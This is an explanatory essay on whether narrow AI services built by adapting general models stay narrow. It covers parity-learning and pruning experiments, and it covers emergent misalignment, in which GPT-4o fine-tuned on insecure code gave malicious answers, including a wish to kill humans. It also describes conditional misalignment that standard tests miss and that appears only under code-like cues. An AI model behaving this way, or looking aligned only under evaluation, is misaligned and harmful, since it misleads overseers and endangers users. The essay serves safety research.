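Developers now usually build a translation service or a coding assistant by adapting a general language model, as Google did with Gemini, instead of training a new network. The service's task is narrow, but the network learned from text on nearly every subject. Measuring only the task therefore misses most of what the network could have learned in training.

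Counting required solutions makes this clearer. Suppose the model's pre-training needs N₁ solutions, and the final stage on the service's own task needs N₂. The whole history needs at least as many as the larger of the two, so a narrow final stage can't make the history narrower. (The network may forget some of what it learned earlier, so the history is an upper limit on what remains.)

In 2019 Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. In 2023 he wrote that language models had shown that one general technology can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers can focus it on one of these jobs with further training or just a prompt, and he thought its generality made this easier. In his view the services model had held up well, because the services stay distinct even when the same technology provides them all.

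But he didn't find the change entirely reassuring, since a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play the part of an AI planning to conquer the world. The change also weakens his argument that strong training for a single task removes unneeded computation, since a general model given a translation prompt hasn't been trained that way.

### Narrow skills that need broader training

Some narrow skills may be very hard to learn alone, which is one reason to start from a general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task that shows how this can happen. Each input contains four switches and 64 random bits, and each switch has its own group of four bits. If only one switch is on, the network has to determine whether the number of ones in that group is odd or even (the group's parity). If all four are on, it has to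 determine the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups. The input doesn't show which bits belong to which switch.

The researchers trained 40 small networks on an equal mix of the four simple problems and the combined one. Twenty-seven of these networks learned the combined problem, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the combined problem alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

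Parity is hard to learn because someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits still can't do better than guess, so gradient descent has very little signal to follow. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four simple parities only has to combine them. For example, if three groups are odd and one is even, the total is odd. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with a single hidden layer learned the combined problem less often (19 out of 40) and much more slowly.

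The combined problem has one fixed rule and a one-bit answer, so it is about as narrow as a task can be. Networks trained only on this problem never learned the skill, so restricting their training didn't produce a safer version of it. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that separately trained services could keep up with general systems, but they couldn't if many useful skills build on each other like this. It is unclear how many do. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

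### Pruning a general network

A developer could also train a network broadly and then remove the skills that a service doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this with networks that had learned two families of parity problems. They wanted the networks to keep solving one family's combined problem (A) but lose the ability to solve the other's (B). They disabled each neuron in turn to see how much it mattered for A, deleted the neurons that mattered least, and repaired the damage with 1,000 more training steps on A.

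Deleting neurons often failed to remove B completely. Even when the researchers deleted as many as they could while keeping A at 98% accuracy, a little retraining often restored some of the network's ability at B. Some neurons mattered for both families. The skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the network's random starting point, and in some networks the same procedure removed B completely.

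Adding a penalty called group lasso during further training on A worked better. If a neuron has weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the penalty adds

λ × √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

to the loss for that neuron, where λ sets the strength. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5λ, and one with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5λ. The penalty falls at the same rate all the way to zero, so it can eliminate a neuron that contributes little to A, whereas an ordinary penalty on squared weights gets weaker as the weights shrink. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing A, and they could not recover B at any level of pruning.

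Michaud and colleagues then tried more realistic tasks. For recognising even digits, pruning a network trained on all ten digits produced smaller networks from less data than training from scratch did. It also beat distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce a trained one's outputs. Pruning again did best when they cut down a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to predict Python code. But after enough further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They didn't test the digit and Python networks on anything else, so the networks may have kept many other skills.

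Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for building narrow systems from general models depend on what makes the general models capable. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they want. If most of its capability comes from a single algorithm, an equally capable narrow system may need that algorithm too. The second case would be worse for task restriction, because the algorithm could be the kind of search that restriction was supposed to avoid.

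### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues found that fine-tuning a general model on one task can change its behaviour far outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. When asked for a wish, it said it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The later GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same training, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

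Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. So the misalignment apparently came more from what the replies implied about the assistant than from the code itself. The experiment doesn't show that the model had become a learned optimizer. The model answered most questions normally, and a model can produce a villain's lines without searching for ways to act on them.

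The number of different examples mattered too. Models trained on 500 examples misbehaved less than models trained on 6,000, according to an unsigned news summary, *AI Models Trained on Insecure Code Exhibit Disturbing Nazi Sympathies*. Two of the original researchers confirm the general result in *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, writing that the effect "depends crucially on data diversity" and that less diverse data leads to less generalisation. This is variation between instances, because the task and the kind of flaw stay the same. To give both models equal training, a developer would have to show each of the 500 examples 12 times as often, which makes them easier to memorise.

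The regression networks similarly memorised when trained on few problems and learned a general rule when trained on many. Here, though, the general rule seems to be something like "act maliciously", which the developers never wanted. A large and varied training set can therefore increase the effect of narrow training on other tasks. The choice of examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing one 20% of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment rate by five percentage points, while removing a different 20% raised it by ten.

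### Why a narrow change spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced the effect to characters that the model had learned to imitate before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" because such a character would be likely to write that code, and the model takes on the character's other habits as well.

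The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training strengthens a representation the model already has. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

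A related explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* summarises an argument that the broad solution is more stable and has lower loss than one confined to the task. This resembles the compression argument for search. Strengthening an existing character may take only a small change to the network, while writing bad code and staying helpful everywhere else requires the network to learn an exception.

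Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that the idea of an evil persona explains too little. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts produced more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Telling a model to act evil produced no such consistent pattern. When they changed the format but not the content, rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average.

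They also compared the directions in which different datasets had shifted the models' activations. Removing a model's own "misalignment direction" reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. This is good evidence against a single persona that takes over every model. It conflicts less with the account of Wang and colleagues, who found several features and different patterns of misbehaviour for different datasets. In both accounts, how far the effects of narrow training spread depends on what the model had learned before it.

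### Replications, failures and hidden effects

Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion weights. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code made all four tested models less aligned, including two large open ones. The same fine-tuning data can therefore misalign some models but not others.

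Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In the runs that showed the effect, stopping training in time preserved 93% of the task skill on average. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found no training schedule that gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower training loss. Both results could be right, because a model's loss can keep falling after it has learned to write insecure code reliably. Stopping early would then give up some accuracy on the training examples but little useful skill.

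Some of the reported misalignment may not be caused by harmful data. In *Position* (2026), models trained on harmless but unusual preferences gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, close to the 4% that another group had reported for misaligned code. The post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* similarly found that the usual test flags models trained on ordinary, harmless data, partly because the test counts answers that don't really fit the definition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark with matched harmless training sets for comparison. These problems cast more doubt on small effects than on GPT-4o's 20% rate of misaligned answers, which the models trained on secure code did not share.

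Tests can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training examples.

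| Model, with 20% insecure code in training | Standard questions | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also looked aligned on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from code. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern after training on the supposedly safe teaching examples, except that it misbehaved when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

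This makes it less reassuring that Wang and colleagues had earlier reversed the misalignment, as measured by ordinary questions, with only about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported almost immediate recovery at first, but attributed much of it to superficial properties of the training data. With those properties controlled, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, so later training had probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

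### Three routes to a narrow service

Suppose three companies each sell a translation system. One trains a new network on translations alone, one distils a general model into a smaller network, and one fine-tunes the general model.

| Route | Training that shaped the network | What it probably leaves in the network |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Translations | Whatever helps with translation, possibly including search |
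| Distilling | Translations produced by the general model, plus that model's own training | Translation skill and some of the general model's other traits |
| Fine-tuning | General text, any later training, then translations | Most of the general model's abilities and characters |

The network trained from scratch is the easiest to assess because it is the only one trained entirely on task data. It can still learn to search if searching improves its performance on the task, as the puzzle networks did. It may also learn about villains from translated novels, but it is much less likely to learn how to act as a villain in a conversation or write working malware, because translation never requires either.

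Distillation trains a student network on a general model's outputs for one task, but those outputs can contain information about more than the task. For example, an image classifier might give a picture of an 8 a 90% chance of being an 8 and a 6% chance of being a 3. A student trained on these probabilities learns something about what a 3 looks like, even if it sees only pictures of even digits. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a stranger case from Owain Evans's research. A model trained to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out references associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models were built from the same base model, so a distilled service is probably safer if its network starts from random weights than if it starts as a copy of the teacher.

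Fine-tuning is usually the cheapest way to get a good service, but it also leaves the most unneeded abilities in the model. The fine-tuned translator might translate every test sentence the same way as the one trained from scratch, yet still write code or give medical advice if someone changed its prompt. Pruning could remove some of those abilities, but the parity networks show that a skill can survive the loss of many neurons. To check whether an unwanted skill has survived, a developer would need to retrain the pruned network on it and see whether it learns faster than a network that never had the skill.
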